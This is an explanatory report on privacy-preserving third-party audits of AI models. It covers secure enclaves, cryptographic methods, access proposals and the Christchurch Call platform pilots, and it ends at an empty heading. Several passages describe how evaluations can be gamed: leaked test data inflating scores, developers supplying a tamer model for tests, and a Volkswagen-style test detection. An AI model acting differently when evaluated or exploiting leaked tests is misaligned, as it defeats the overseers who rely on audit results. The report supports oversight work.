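# Private third-party audits of AI models: proposals and pilots from structured transparency to double-blind evaluation

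## What each side of an AI audit wants to keep secret, and the tools for keeping it

In a third-party audit of an AI model, an external evaluator tests a model that another company, the developer, built. The evaluator can be a government institute, a university group, a nonprofit or a hired firm. Developers test their own models too, but they have an interest in how the results look, and outsiders cannot check most of what they report. Audits of proprietary models are awkward to run because the developer wants to keep the model secret, the evaluator often wants to keep the test secret, and under the usual arrangements one of them has to give up that secrecy.

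Since 2020, researchers, governments and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, have looked for technical ways to audit AI models while protecting each side's secrets. They draw on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a computation use data without disclosing it to everyone involved. The first trials were on the recommendation algorithms of social media platforms. A 2024 trial with the AI company Anthropic and a British government institute used public stand-ins for the secret material, and a 2026 trial was run on one of Google's Gemini models. The technologies differ a good deal in what they hide, whether they prove anything, and whom each side still has to trust.

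### A biology test, seen from both sides

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute tests for misuse, such as a chatbot helping someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The model answers short open-ended questions and attempts some longer tasks, and a second language model grades the answers against rubrics that domain experts wrote. The institute calibrates this automatic grader against scores from human experts. For a hazardous question, the rubric is probably more sensitive than the question, because it sets out the essential components of a right answer and is therefore close to a set of instructions.

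The institute has two reasons to keep this material secret. It could help somebody cause harm, and if the questions get into a model's training data, the model's score goes up without any change in its abilities. This contamination can be accidental or deliberate. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one investigation that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered, and another in which score inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

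Someone who never sees a test's questions can still game it by knowing how the evaluator scores it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and it ran the emission controls properly only then. They point out that an AI developer would not need to detect the test this way, since it usually knows when one is taking place and keeps control of the system throughout.

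The company worries about the privacy of its users, the security of its systems and the value of its intellectual property. Beers and Toner (2025) call these three concerns legitimate in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The most valuable single item is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run the model. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and note that governments have also begun to treat the theft of weights as a matter of national security. The inference code, the software that uses the weights to turn a question into an answer, reveals the model's architecture. This is also valuable because, by one estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of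 performance about every eight months. User privacy becomes a concern when an evaluator asks for chat logs or training data, which many audits need, though the biology test does not.

Some of these secrets are what the other side needs. An institute that wants to know the most a model could do for a malicious user would like to test a version without the safety training, which is the version a company is most reluctant to share. The company wants some assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work, which means seeing the test questions.

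### Two ordinary routes and what each gives away

Most outside tests go through the company's application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send prompts to the model on the company's servers and receive replies. The weights stay on those servers, but the test questions arrive there in readable text, and the evaluator has to rely on a promise that nobody will record them. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether developers apply it to external evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify that they had. Because questions might be recorded, the keepers of ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

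An API also prevents the institute from seeing which model is answering. A developer could provide a cautious version for the test and release a more compliant one to customers, so the results would not describe the model people use. An API can also reveal some of the company's secrets. If it returns the probabilities behind each word, which evaluators want because they make the statistics more efficient, a patient user can work out undisclosed facts about the model, such as the width of its internal layers.

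Alternatively, the company could hand over the weights, and the institute could run the test on its own machines without showing anyone else the questions. Any evaluator can already do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The developer of a proprietary model would be handing over a copy of its main asset that it could not take back. Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators do get direct access to weights for particular high-stakes work, but mostly those with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outsider readable weights for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to keep a test secret.

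Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same trade-off from inside Google, in which either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights. They add that no-logging rules and strict contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential". This is a developer's account of its own conduct. It may well be true, but an evaluator would have trouble checking it, because training on a leaked question leaves no obvious mark on a model.

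### Privacy, verification and limits on the result

A private audit like the biology test needs three separate properties, and a technology can supply one without supplying the others.

Input privacy means that nobody sees another party's secrets while the computation runs, so the company does not see the questions and the institute does not see the weights. Verification, which Trask and colleagues call veracity, means proof that the agreed test ran on the agreed model. In their example of a failure, a computer operator pretends to run a customer's program, runs something else, and sends back made-up results. Output limits concern what the result itself reveals. An average score over five hundred questions reveals little about any one question or about the weights, but a company that received a full transcript of the answers would learn a great deal about the questions.

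An audit can easily provide one of the three without the others. A sealed machine could hide everything from everybody but contain the wrong model, which would make the score worthless. A developer could publish a valid proof that a certain model earned a certain score, but only after reading every question to produce it. And if the agreed program prints the weights at the end, secrecy during the run won't protect the company. Structured transparency, a framework from 2020, divides the same requirements into five parts.

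### Sending the question to the data

In remote data science, the evaluator sends analysis code to the data's owner, who runs it and returns only approved results. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the procedure. The developer loads its data or model on a server, along with a mock version that has the same structure but invented contents. The evaluator writes and submits audit code based on the mock version. If the developer approves the code, the server runs it on the real data or model and the evaluator downloads the result. The US government already uses a similar manual process, in which researchers with special clearance enter a secure building, leave their code behind, and receive results only after a review.

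This gives the evaluator more freedom than an ordinary API, which supports only the kinds of questions its designers foresaw, and the developer keeps its secrets. But the developer reads all the code, including any test questions, so on its own the method doesn't protect the evaluator's secrets in the biology test. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer ran the approved code on the real model and complete records. Beers and Toner mention that future versions could include a check against developers who delete a model's logs or swap an audited model for an unaudited one.

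### Noise in the answer

Differential privacy deals only with outputs, and with one sort of secret: facts about individual people. Somebody who holds the raw data adds random noise to each result before releasing it. The guarantee has an exact form. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's records, and a randomised procedure M that produces the published result. M is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

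Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε at 0.1, including a given person in the data makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so a reader of the result learns very little about that person. Each further result uses up more of an allowance called the privacy budget, and a careful owner stops answering when it runs out.

Differential privacy makes results less accurate. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise whose average size is 1/ε, which is 10 in this example. That hardly matters in a count of 50,000 views, but it makes a count of 30 unreliable. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also warns in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025) that the noise does most damage to small samples. Its report says differential privacy makes identifying an individual "impossible", which is too strong, since the formula limits the leak without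 eliminating it. Differential privacy suits audits of user logs, but it is of little use in the biology test, where the secrets are questions and weights and the data contains no information about people.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Three further technologies come from cryptography proper.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data while it stays encrypted. In a toy version of the RSA cipher, a number is encrypted by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the two encrypted numbers and reducing again gives 17, which is also the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Someone can therefore do the multiplication without being told the original numbers or their product. Anybody could guess numbers this small; real systems use enormous ones, and other schemes. Ofcom distinguishes partial schemes, which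 allow one kind of operation, from full ones, which allow any calculation but require much more computation.

In the biology test, the institute would encrypt its questions with its own key, and the company would run the model on the encrypted text. Only the institute could decrypt the questions and answers, so the company would learn nothing about the test. The institute still could not tell which model produced the answers, because an encrypted answer from the wrong model looks like any other. The company, unable to read the questions, could no longer check that the institute was keeping to the agreement.

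Secure multi-party computation splits the work among several parties so that none of them sees the others' inputs. One way is to cut each secret into random-looking pieces. Suppose the company holds the number 42, the institute holds 30, and sums wrap around at 100, so that 108 becomes 8. The company splits 42 into 17 and 25 and sends the 25 to the institute. The institute splits 30 into 91 and 39 and sends the 91 to the company. The company adds 17 and 91 to get 8, and the institute adds 25 and 39 to get 64. Adding 8 and 64 gives the correct total, 72, and neither side has seen the other's number. With a sum of only two numbers, each side could still work out the other's by subtracting its own from the total, because the method does nothing to limit outputs. Multiplication takes extra rounds of messages, and a language model does an enormous number of multiplications.

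In secure multiparty computation with two parties, each relies on keeping its own share private. With more parties, secrecy fails if enough of them pool their shares. The simpler protocols also assume that everyone follows the rules, while stronger ones detect a party that deviates. Neither kind verifies that the company entered the model's real weights.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that it cannot later match to different weights. It then runs the test and attaches a proof that the committed weights produced the answers to the test questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A developer that has swapped the model cannot produce a valid proof, provided that the mathematical assumptions behind it hold and,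 in some proof systems, that the secret numbers from a one-time setup were destroyed.

Bucknall and colleagues examined two published designs for audits of this kind and found that both assume the model's owner can see the whole audit, including the test. The zero-knowledge proofs in those designs protect the company and reassure the institute about the result, but the hazardous questions still sit on the company's machines. Showing that the committed model is the one customers get requires a further proof, or routinely publishing the same fingerprint for the deployed version.

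### Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected part of a processor whose memory is encrypted to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. In an audit, the model's weights and the test questions go into the enclave, an agreed program runs the test, and only the agreed result comes out.

To keep data secret, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave writes to working memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud administrator who inspected the memory would find scrambled data. For verification, the chip derives a private signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.

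With those keys the chip can carry out attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in detail, and it goes in this order:

1. Measure. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, the layer beneath it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anybody has altered even one character.
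2. Sign. The chip puts the hashes in a report and signs it. The report also contains a public key that this enclave has just generated, which ties the encrypted connection to this enclave and no other machine, and a random number from whoever asked for the report, which shows that it is not an old one replayed.
3. Compare. The institute and the company each check the signature and set the hashes against the values they expect.
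4. Release. If every value matches, the institute sends its questions and the company sends its weights. If one does not, neither sends anything.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because a hash identifies a program only to someone who knows which program produces it. The clean solution is for the software's developers to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical copy with the same hash. Otherwise, a party can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one.

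A program can have the correct hash and still leak data. If the attested software lets an administrator log in remotely, or copies its inputs to another server, attestation will still succeed. Both sides therefore have to read the code or trust somebody who has, which is a problem when the inference code is itself a trade secret. The lowest layers, the chip's own firmware, are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

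Attestation of the software does not cover the weights, which arrive as data after the software has been measured, so it would not expose a company that loaded a tamer model than the one it released. The institute can confirm that the enclave holds the right model only if the program fingerprints the weights as they come in and the institute has a fingerprint of the released model to compare.

### What "cryptographic" promises

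The table sets the six technologies side by side as they would apply to the audit of a proprietary model.

| Technology | What it hides | What it proves | Whom the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote data science | The developer's model and data, from the evaluator | Nothing by itself | The developer, to run the approved code on the real material |
| Differential privacy | Any one person's contribution to a published result | A ceiling on the leak about that person, if the noise is right | Whoever holds the raw data and adds the noise |
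| Homomorphic encryption | Questions and answers, from the developer; the weights stay at home | Nothing by itself | The developer, to use the agreed model |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's inputs, from the others | In stronger protocols, that everybody followed the rules | The parties, to supply genuine inputs; with three or more, enough of them not to collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, from the evaluator; in the published audit designs, not the questions | That the committed model gave the stated result | The developer, with the questions and to deploy the same model |
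| Secure enclave with attestation | Weights and questions, from the other side and from the cloud operator | Which software is running | The chip maker, the cloud operator, and whoever checked the software |

People in this field call nearly all of these tools "cryptographic", but they offer two different kinds of assurance. Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs rest on mathematics. Programming mistakes aside, breaking them means solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve or, in the case of multi-party computation, persuading the parties to pool their pieces. An enclave also uses sound mathematics, for its signatures and encrypted memory, but its security depends on secrets held in a physical chip. If the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, or a chip's secrets leak, someone can sign a false report of what software is running.

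Trask and colleagues do not call an enclave trustless, but they say the cloud operator and the hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break it. That seems true in favorable cases but not in general. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, lists attacks on earlier secure hardware, including fault injection, which disturbs a chip until it makes a revealing error, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. An operator with physical access and a working attack would not need the manufacturer's help. Security therefore depends partly on the operator's good conduct, which matters most when the operator is also a party to the audit, as Google was when its own cloud hosted the 2026 Gemini test.

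## Proposals for private audit access, 2020 to 2024

Most of these tools existed by 2020, but specialists in different fields had developed them separately and discussed them in different terms. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave them a common vocabulary. The group came from OpenMined and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Andrew Trask was the first author of both this paper and *Double Blind Evals* six years later. The paper's examples came from research data, household electricity meters and credit scoring, and AI audits were not yet its main subject. The credit scoring example comes closest to an audit, since an outsider would check whether a scoring algorithm is fair without the algorithm becoming public.

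In their definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules set in advance about who can learn what and when, and what they can do with it. One of their examples is a sniffer dog, which lets an officer find out whether a bag contains explosives without learning anything else about its contents.

### Why sharing information means losing control of it

Trask and colleagues examined why people so often have to choose between using information and protecting it. The first reason they give is that anyone who receives information can copy it and then pass it on or use it for something else, usually with only the law to stop them. Both of the usual ways to audit an AI model, through an API or with a copy of the weights, have this problem.

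People also tend to reveal more than the one fact somebody needs, which the paper calls the bundling problem. A customer who shows a barman a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their address, but the barman couldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the licence. The same problem arises when an institute wants one score from a model but can only get it by receiving the whole model.

The traditional remedy is an intermediary, such as an accounting firm, which could hold both the weights and the biology questions and report the score. The firm would then know more than either side, and somebody would have to watch it. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later added the edit problem, which is that whoever stores information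 can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient can't tell. A developer could edit a usage log this way before an audit, or change a model after one.

Trask and colleagues thought the copying problem was impossible to solve, but they argued that people need to make fewer copies than they assume. If a computation can run on data that nobody reads, a company has a weaker case for needing a copy to provide its service. In 2020 this was still largely a prediction, because the field lacked general-purpose software for such computations.

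### The five parts, applied to the biology test

The framework divides a well-controlled exchange into five parts, which the paper explains with the example of a posted letter. All five appear in the biology test.

Input privacy allows information to be processed without being revealed to whoever processes it, much as an envelope lets the post office carry a letter without reading it. In a private audit, it has to protect the questions, the rubrics and the model's weights throughout the computation. The model's answers need the same protection, because a detailed answer to a hazardous question reveals most of the question.

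Output privacy concerns what a recipient can infer from the result. The institute needs at least a sample of the full answers to check its automatic grader. The company should get far less, perhaps only a total score, although that would give it little idea what to fix. The institute's access also needs limits on how many prompts it may send and whether it sees output probabilities.

Input verification, like a signature on a letter, proves where an input came from or some particular fact about it. The company would sign a fingerprint of the weights it released to customers, and the institute would check that the same weights went into the test. In turn, if independent biologists signed a statement that every question falls within the agreed subject, the company could accept the test set without reading it. Trask and colleagues thought these tools were perhaps the most promising and the least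 used, because they already worked well for messages but few people knew about them.

In the test, output verification means proof that the model answered every question, that the agreed grader marked all the answers, and that nobody dropped unfavorable answers before calculating the score. A tax inspector gets this kind of proof by reading the accounts, which exposes the information in them. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would let the institute check the calculation without seeing the company's weights.

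Flow governance settles who has the authority to change the arrangement. The institute will eventually want to add fifty questions or repeat the test on the next version of the model, and the company may want to stop it. If the institute, the company and a third body each held a piece of a key, and any two pieces could start a run, no single party could start or block one. Secure multi-party computation can enforce this rule, but the company must first agree to it.

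### Structured access, and the step to AI audits

Shevlane (2022) asked in *Structured Access* how a developer could let people use a powerful model without giving them the means to misuse it. He argued that a model is both information and a tool, and that releasing only part of the information is a poor way to control the tool. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code that produced text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no replies from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

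A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can vet users, set quotas, forbid some uses, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane called this approach structured access, and his early example was OpenAI's API for its GPT-3 models. He distinguished it from structured transparency, which governs what people know about a system, because structured access also governs what they can do with it.

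Shevlane also proposed a way for outside researchers to study a model's internals. They could upload a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer would run it on the private model and send back the results. This applies remote data science to the model itself, and it likewise doesn't keep the evaluator's work private from the developer. Structured access also gives the developer a reason to read the evaluator's questions, because it limits misuse partly by monitoring what users send. He notes that monitoring could preserve users' privacy, citing the 2020 paper, but doesn't develop the idea.

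Bluemke and colleagues, three of whose four members had also worked on the 2020 paper, joined the two lines of work in 2023. They used the five parts to analyze outside scrutiny of frontier models. A developer could let researchers run specified computations without giving them a copy of the model, prove which version they had tested, and show that it had not altered their evaluation code. They also proposed a public registry of audited models, which would let a customer confirm that the model answering is the one that passed. Their account of outside scrutiny treated the developer's secrets as the ones to protect, but the same techniques would work equally well for protecting an evaluator's private test set, the main subject of the 2025 position paper by Bucknall and colleagues.

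### How much an evaluator needs to see

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish what access researchers actually use and what they lack. They collected 66 safety papers, starting from the output of five AI organisations since 2020 and adding papers that cited it, and they interviewed 12 researchers. They sorted access into five kinds:

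- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the replies, perhaps with the probabilities behind them;
- fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model;
- inspecting the model's internals;
- modifying those internals while the model runs;
- background material, such as the training data, earlier versions or facts about how the developer trained the model.

Company researchers studied models their employers had built in 26 of 37 papers. Only one of the 18 academic papers used a model its own team had built. Six papers in the whole collection relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. Interviewees similarly said that many tests of what a model can do need little more than the ability to send it a lot of prompts.

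A count of published papers probably understates the need for deeper access, because it misses research that a lack of access prevented. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that a lack of access often decided which projects they took on. Eight complained that companies withheld basic facts about their models. In one case from the literature, a researcher's explanations of a model's behaviour assumed that its developer had trained it with human feedback. The researcher learned after publication that this was wrong, so the explanations no longer applied.

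Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers internally, requires the most access. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Interviewees disagreed about whether a developer could provide this access while hiding the model's numerical values. One thought an outsider could map where in a model something happens without seeing those values. Another thought any useful tool of this kind would reveal the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

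Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API that would tell researchers which model they were using, keep old versions available, return output probabilities and allow fine-tuning. It would reserve the more sensitive functions for more trusted researchers. They worried about leaks, and pointed out that even a model's size can give competitors a target. They mentioned the schemes of Bluemke and colleagues and of OpenMined as possible technical safeguards, still under development.

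A related argument concerned black-box access, in which the evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies. White-box access to a model's internals lets an evaluator mount stronger attacks on its safeguards and fine-tune it. Documents about how the company trained and tested the model, sometimes called outside-the-box access, help the evaluator decide where to look. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), includes the argument that auditors need whatever access a malicious outsider would have after stealing the model. A thief with the weights could train the safeguards away, and a test through the ordinary API would not show how the model behaves without them.

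*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) asks for less. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and exposes the developer to less risk. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong when the auditor can't tell which version is answering. The rest of the disagreement is partly about the purpose of the audit. By prompting the released model, the biology institute could learn what an ordinary customer can get from it, but not what a determined attacker could.

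*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued for giving outside auditors access to AI products, drawing on fields where audits are routine, such as finance, environmental protection and health care. Every scheme it surveyed in those fields gave auditors some access to confidential premises or records, while outsiders who wanted to examine AI products struggled to get it. The paper argued that access would not be enough without clear standards, rules on what happens to the findings, and auditors whom the audited company does not select or pay. As a cautionary example, it cited HireVue, a seller of hiring software, which hired a consultancy to audit its system and then controlled how the results were released.

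Privacy technology could supply some of these kinds of access much more easily than others.

| Access | Who asked for it | Could privacy technology supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, as a minimum | Yes. An enclave could also hide the prompts from the developer |
| Fine-tuning | Bucknall and Trager | In principle, inside an enclave that releases test results and keeps the altered model |
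| Model internals | Bucknall and Trager, for interpretability | Partly. The developer can run an evaluator's code, but useful results may reveal the architecture |
| Usage logs and training data | OpenMined | Yes, through remote data science, with added noise where records concern individuals |
| Documents and facts about training | Bucknall and Trager | Hardly. Somebody has to read them, so a confidentiality agreement does more |
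| Independent auditors and rules on publication | Raji and colleagues | No |

### OpenMined's five setups, and what existed by 2024

In June 2023 OpenMined published the first part of its guide to auditing someone else's AI model. It proposed five setups and suggested choosing among them based on budget, how much the two sides trust each other, and the kind of question the evaluator wants to ask.

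Setup 1 is the cheapest and covers only fixed datasets, such as a usage log or a training set. Setups 2 and 3 widen the range of questions, and the more expensive Setups 3 to 5 add checks that the material is genuine. No setup requires the developer to trust the evaluator, but in Setup 1 the evaluator has to trust the developer completely about what it loaded onto the server. OpenMined says that faking or swapping the material would be very difficult in a properly run Setup 5.

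The guide gives working instructions for Setup 1 only. In the demonstration, the "developer" loads a small log of exchanges with GPT-2, an old and openly available language model, and the "auditor" submits code that scores the replies for toxicity. The developer runs this code on the real log and sees the result before deciding whether to release it to the auditor. That may be sensible in a tutorial, because it lets the developer check the output for private data, but in a real audit it would also let a company withhold a result it didn't like.

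OpenMined started with logs because it considered tests with invented prompts to be speculation about how people might use a model, whereas logs record what people did. But logs don't cover what happens after the user closes the app. A video service doesn't know whether its recommendations made somebody lose a night's sleep, and finding out would require combining its records with data held by others, such as hospitals or banks. Few intermediaries are both neutral and competent in all these fields, so OpenMined suggested a secure enclave in which each data owner could veto any use of its own records.

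In 2023, OpenMined presented the enclave mainly as a way to protect third parties' data. An evaluator's secret questions are also third-party data, and the 2024 trial with Anthropic used an enclave to protect them. The guide left two questions for later instalments: how an auditor would know that the results were not fake, and how a customer would know that the model answering them was the one audited.

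Few of the proposals had been built and tried by the end of 2024. OpenMined's PySyft software worked well enough for the Christchurch Call pilots, in which outside researchers submitted code and platforms approved it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, had demonstrated with OpenMined how outsiders could query a non-public training dataset without access to the model or to sensitive data. The enclave trial had used public stand-ins. In their report on it, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask and colleagues wrote that the earlier concepts had "largely remained theoretical". The registry of audited models and shared control among several organisations were still proposals.

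### The developer as gatekeeper

These schemes protect the developer's secrets largely by letting the developer decide what may run. Beers and Toner acknowledged in 2025 that in every deployment of OpenMined's workflow up to then, the system's owner could approve or deny each research question. A company could block an investigation of a suspected harm, or keep asking for revisions until the question was harmless. The audit would still look independent because outsiders wrote the code.

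There is some reason to expect this. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These cases show the incentive to suppress criticism, though they involved employees and so don't show how a company would treat outside evaluators. Shevlane acknowledges in his own chapter that critics may not trust companies with a commercial interest to decide who gets which capabilities. Trask and colleagues had also conceded in 2020 that their tools enforce whatever rules somebody chooses, so one always has to ask for whom the arrangement is ideal.

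The developer has a legitimate reason to review requests, since an unreviewed program might print the weights or users' private conversations. Any workable scheme needs somebody to read the code or an automatic limit on its output. The dispute is over whether the developer alone should decide which requests to allow, and whether it may refuse one for reasons other than security.

Some proposals would give the decision about access to someone other than the developer. Bucknall and Trager suggested a review board independent of the firm's research activities, though the firm could still appoint it. They also suggested a separate organisation to mediate between developers and researchers. Shevlane proposed a neutral third party in a companion post, GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended an independently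 mediated access programme. Bluemke and colleagues would use technical controls to make a sensitive model available only when several parties approve, perhaps including funders or groups that protect vulnerable people. This would prevent one party from misusing the model on its own, but it would not help if the developer refused to take part, because the developer must first place the model under those controls.

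Shevlane also responds to people who would rather see companies publish their models. He argues that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that it may mainly benefit people who already have power. He compares it to handcuffs, which help the police no matter how widely they are sold, because only the police may make arrests. This is a fair point about open release, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose question the company has rejected.

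Beers and Toner argue that once an outsider can run a test without seeing the weights or the users' data, companies can no longer cite privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive grounds for refusing. The argument is strongest for simple analyses of logs. They admit that scaling the enclave setup to the largest models would take significant engineering work, so a developer could still say in 2024 that the private method was not ready for its system.

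Legal compulsion is the most direct answer to the objection, and most of these writers eventually suggest it. Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers to give external researchers some minimum access for interpretability tests. Beers and Toner wanted legislation as a backstop for projects that companies would rather decline, as well as legal protection for auditors against lawsuits and account suspensions. They cited a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

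The European Union had already gone further with its Digital Services Act, which, as NTIA notes, requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data, including data on their algorithms. Raji and colleagues had objected that the Act gave this access only to academics, leaving out journalists and civil society groups. The Act was also written for platforms, so it would not obviously cover a company that only sells access to a language model.

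Meanwhile, OpenMined was developing a way for researchers to keep their audit code private as well as their data. Beers and Toner expected this to reduce oversight by model owners. A developer that can't read the code can't reject it because of what it tests. It also can't see whether the code copies out the weights, so it would have to rely on strict automatic limits on what leaves the enclave.

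## The Christchurch Call audits of LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2022 to 2024

OpenMined first tried its workflow on social media data at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video site. Four researchers studied records of what the platforms' recommendation algorithms had shown users, without getting a copy. The work was part of the Christchurch Call, an international campaign against terrorist material online, and New Zealand and Microsoft helped pay for it.

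### From the 2019 attack to the 2022 launch

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people and injured 50 more at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A New Zealand government report later found that material he had come across online helped radicalise him. Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and technology companies together to adopt the Christchurch Call, a pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its supporters also promised to review algorithms that might push users towards such content or spread it further. OpenMined puts the membership at 55 governments and 18 online service providers in its case study for the UK government, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*.

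The promise about algorithms was hard to keep because researchers need to know who saw what to find out whether a recommendation system draws people towards extremism. Those records contain personal data, and the companies that hold them regard their algorithms as trade secrets. InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call* reports that several speakers at the Call's 2022 summit complained that little had happened on these commitments and that third parties still couldn't audit the algorithms.

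The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body of governments and experts, had been working on the same problem. One of its project groups surveyed ways to study how recommendation systems affect users. The group distinguished external methods, which outsiders can use without the company's help, from the internal methods that companies use on their own systems, and argued for the internal ones. A company can give two groups of users different versions of an algorithm and compare the effects, whereas an outsider sees only what appears on a screen.

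The group presented its plan for a fact-finding study at GPAI's 2021 summit and spent the next year looking for a company that would try it. It held talks with Twitter, several governments, the Call's working group on algorithms and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes the scheme that came out of the Call's 2022 summit as a pilot of the kind the group had advocated.

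Ardern and Macron announced that scheme, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in September 2022, with New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft as partners. AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022) reproduces the launch statement, which gives a budget of about US$1.5 million and a schedule of about nine months. OpenMined would build the software and test it on synthetic data, and then trusted partners would use it on real data and show that they could reproduce results.

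Microsoft pledged $500,000, about a third of the planned cost, for research on privacy-enhancing technologies and the social effects of recommendation systems. New Zealand also contributed money, though the statement doesn't give the amount, and coordinated the project with the Call's other supporters. The partners acknowledged that the initiative would not reveal everything about the effects of algorithms, but they hoped to get researchers the data needed to study them.

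Press commentary in New Zealand was sceptical. RNZ (2022), the public broadcaster, asked whether the project could achieve much without the biggest platforms. *On How The Christchurch Call Serves Big Tech*, published by the news site Scoop, questioned the companies' motives. It argued that a company that understands how users get drawn into extreme content could use the same knowledge to draw them towards advertising, and that working through a nonprofit doesn't remove the danger. That seems a weak objection to the pilots, since the platforms already held every record the researchers analysed. RNZ's doubt has held up better, because neither Facebook nor YouTube took part.

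### What happened to Twitter's part

Twitter was supposed to go first. In 2021 its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team had published a study of how the platform's algorithm amplified political content. Under the plan, trusted outsiders would repeat that study on Twitter's own data through OpenMined's system. OpenMined had announced its work with the same team in *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*, where it acknowledged that it was still testing whether the approach could work.

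Repeating the Twitter study would have been a good test of the method, because Twitter had already published its results and anyone could have checked whether outsiders using the new system got the same ones. The study also compared users of the ranked timeline with a randomly chosen group that Twitter had kept off it. This made it possible to separate the algorithm's effect from what users would have seen anyway, which neither of the later audits could do.

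The outside replication does not seem to have happened. OpenMined's case study names Twitter as a founding partner but lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as platforms where OpenMined deployed its software. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, five weeks after the launch, and the company laid off most of the ethics team within days. The takeover and layoffs are the likely reason, though OpenMined's account doesn't give one. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter similar to the one with Dailymotion but report no results from it.

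At the launch, Microsoft had offered to look for a different platform on which to test the system. Microsoft, the project's corporate funder, owns LinkedIn, one of the two platforms the researchers audited. This limits what LinkedIn's participation can show about other companies' willingness to be audited, though it doesn't make the LinkedIn numbers wrong. Dailymotion was not a launch partner, so its participation is better evidence that a platform with no stake in the project might agree to an audit.

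### How the platforms ran an outsider's code

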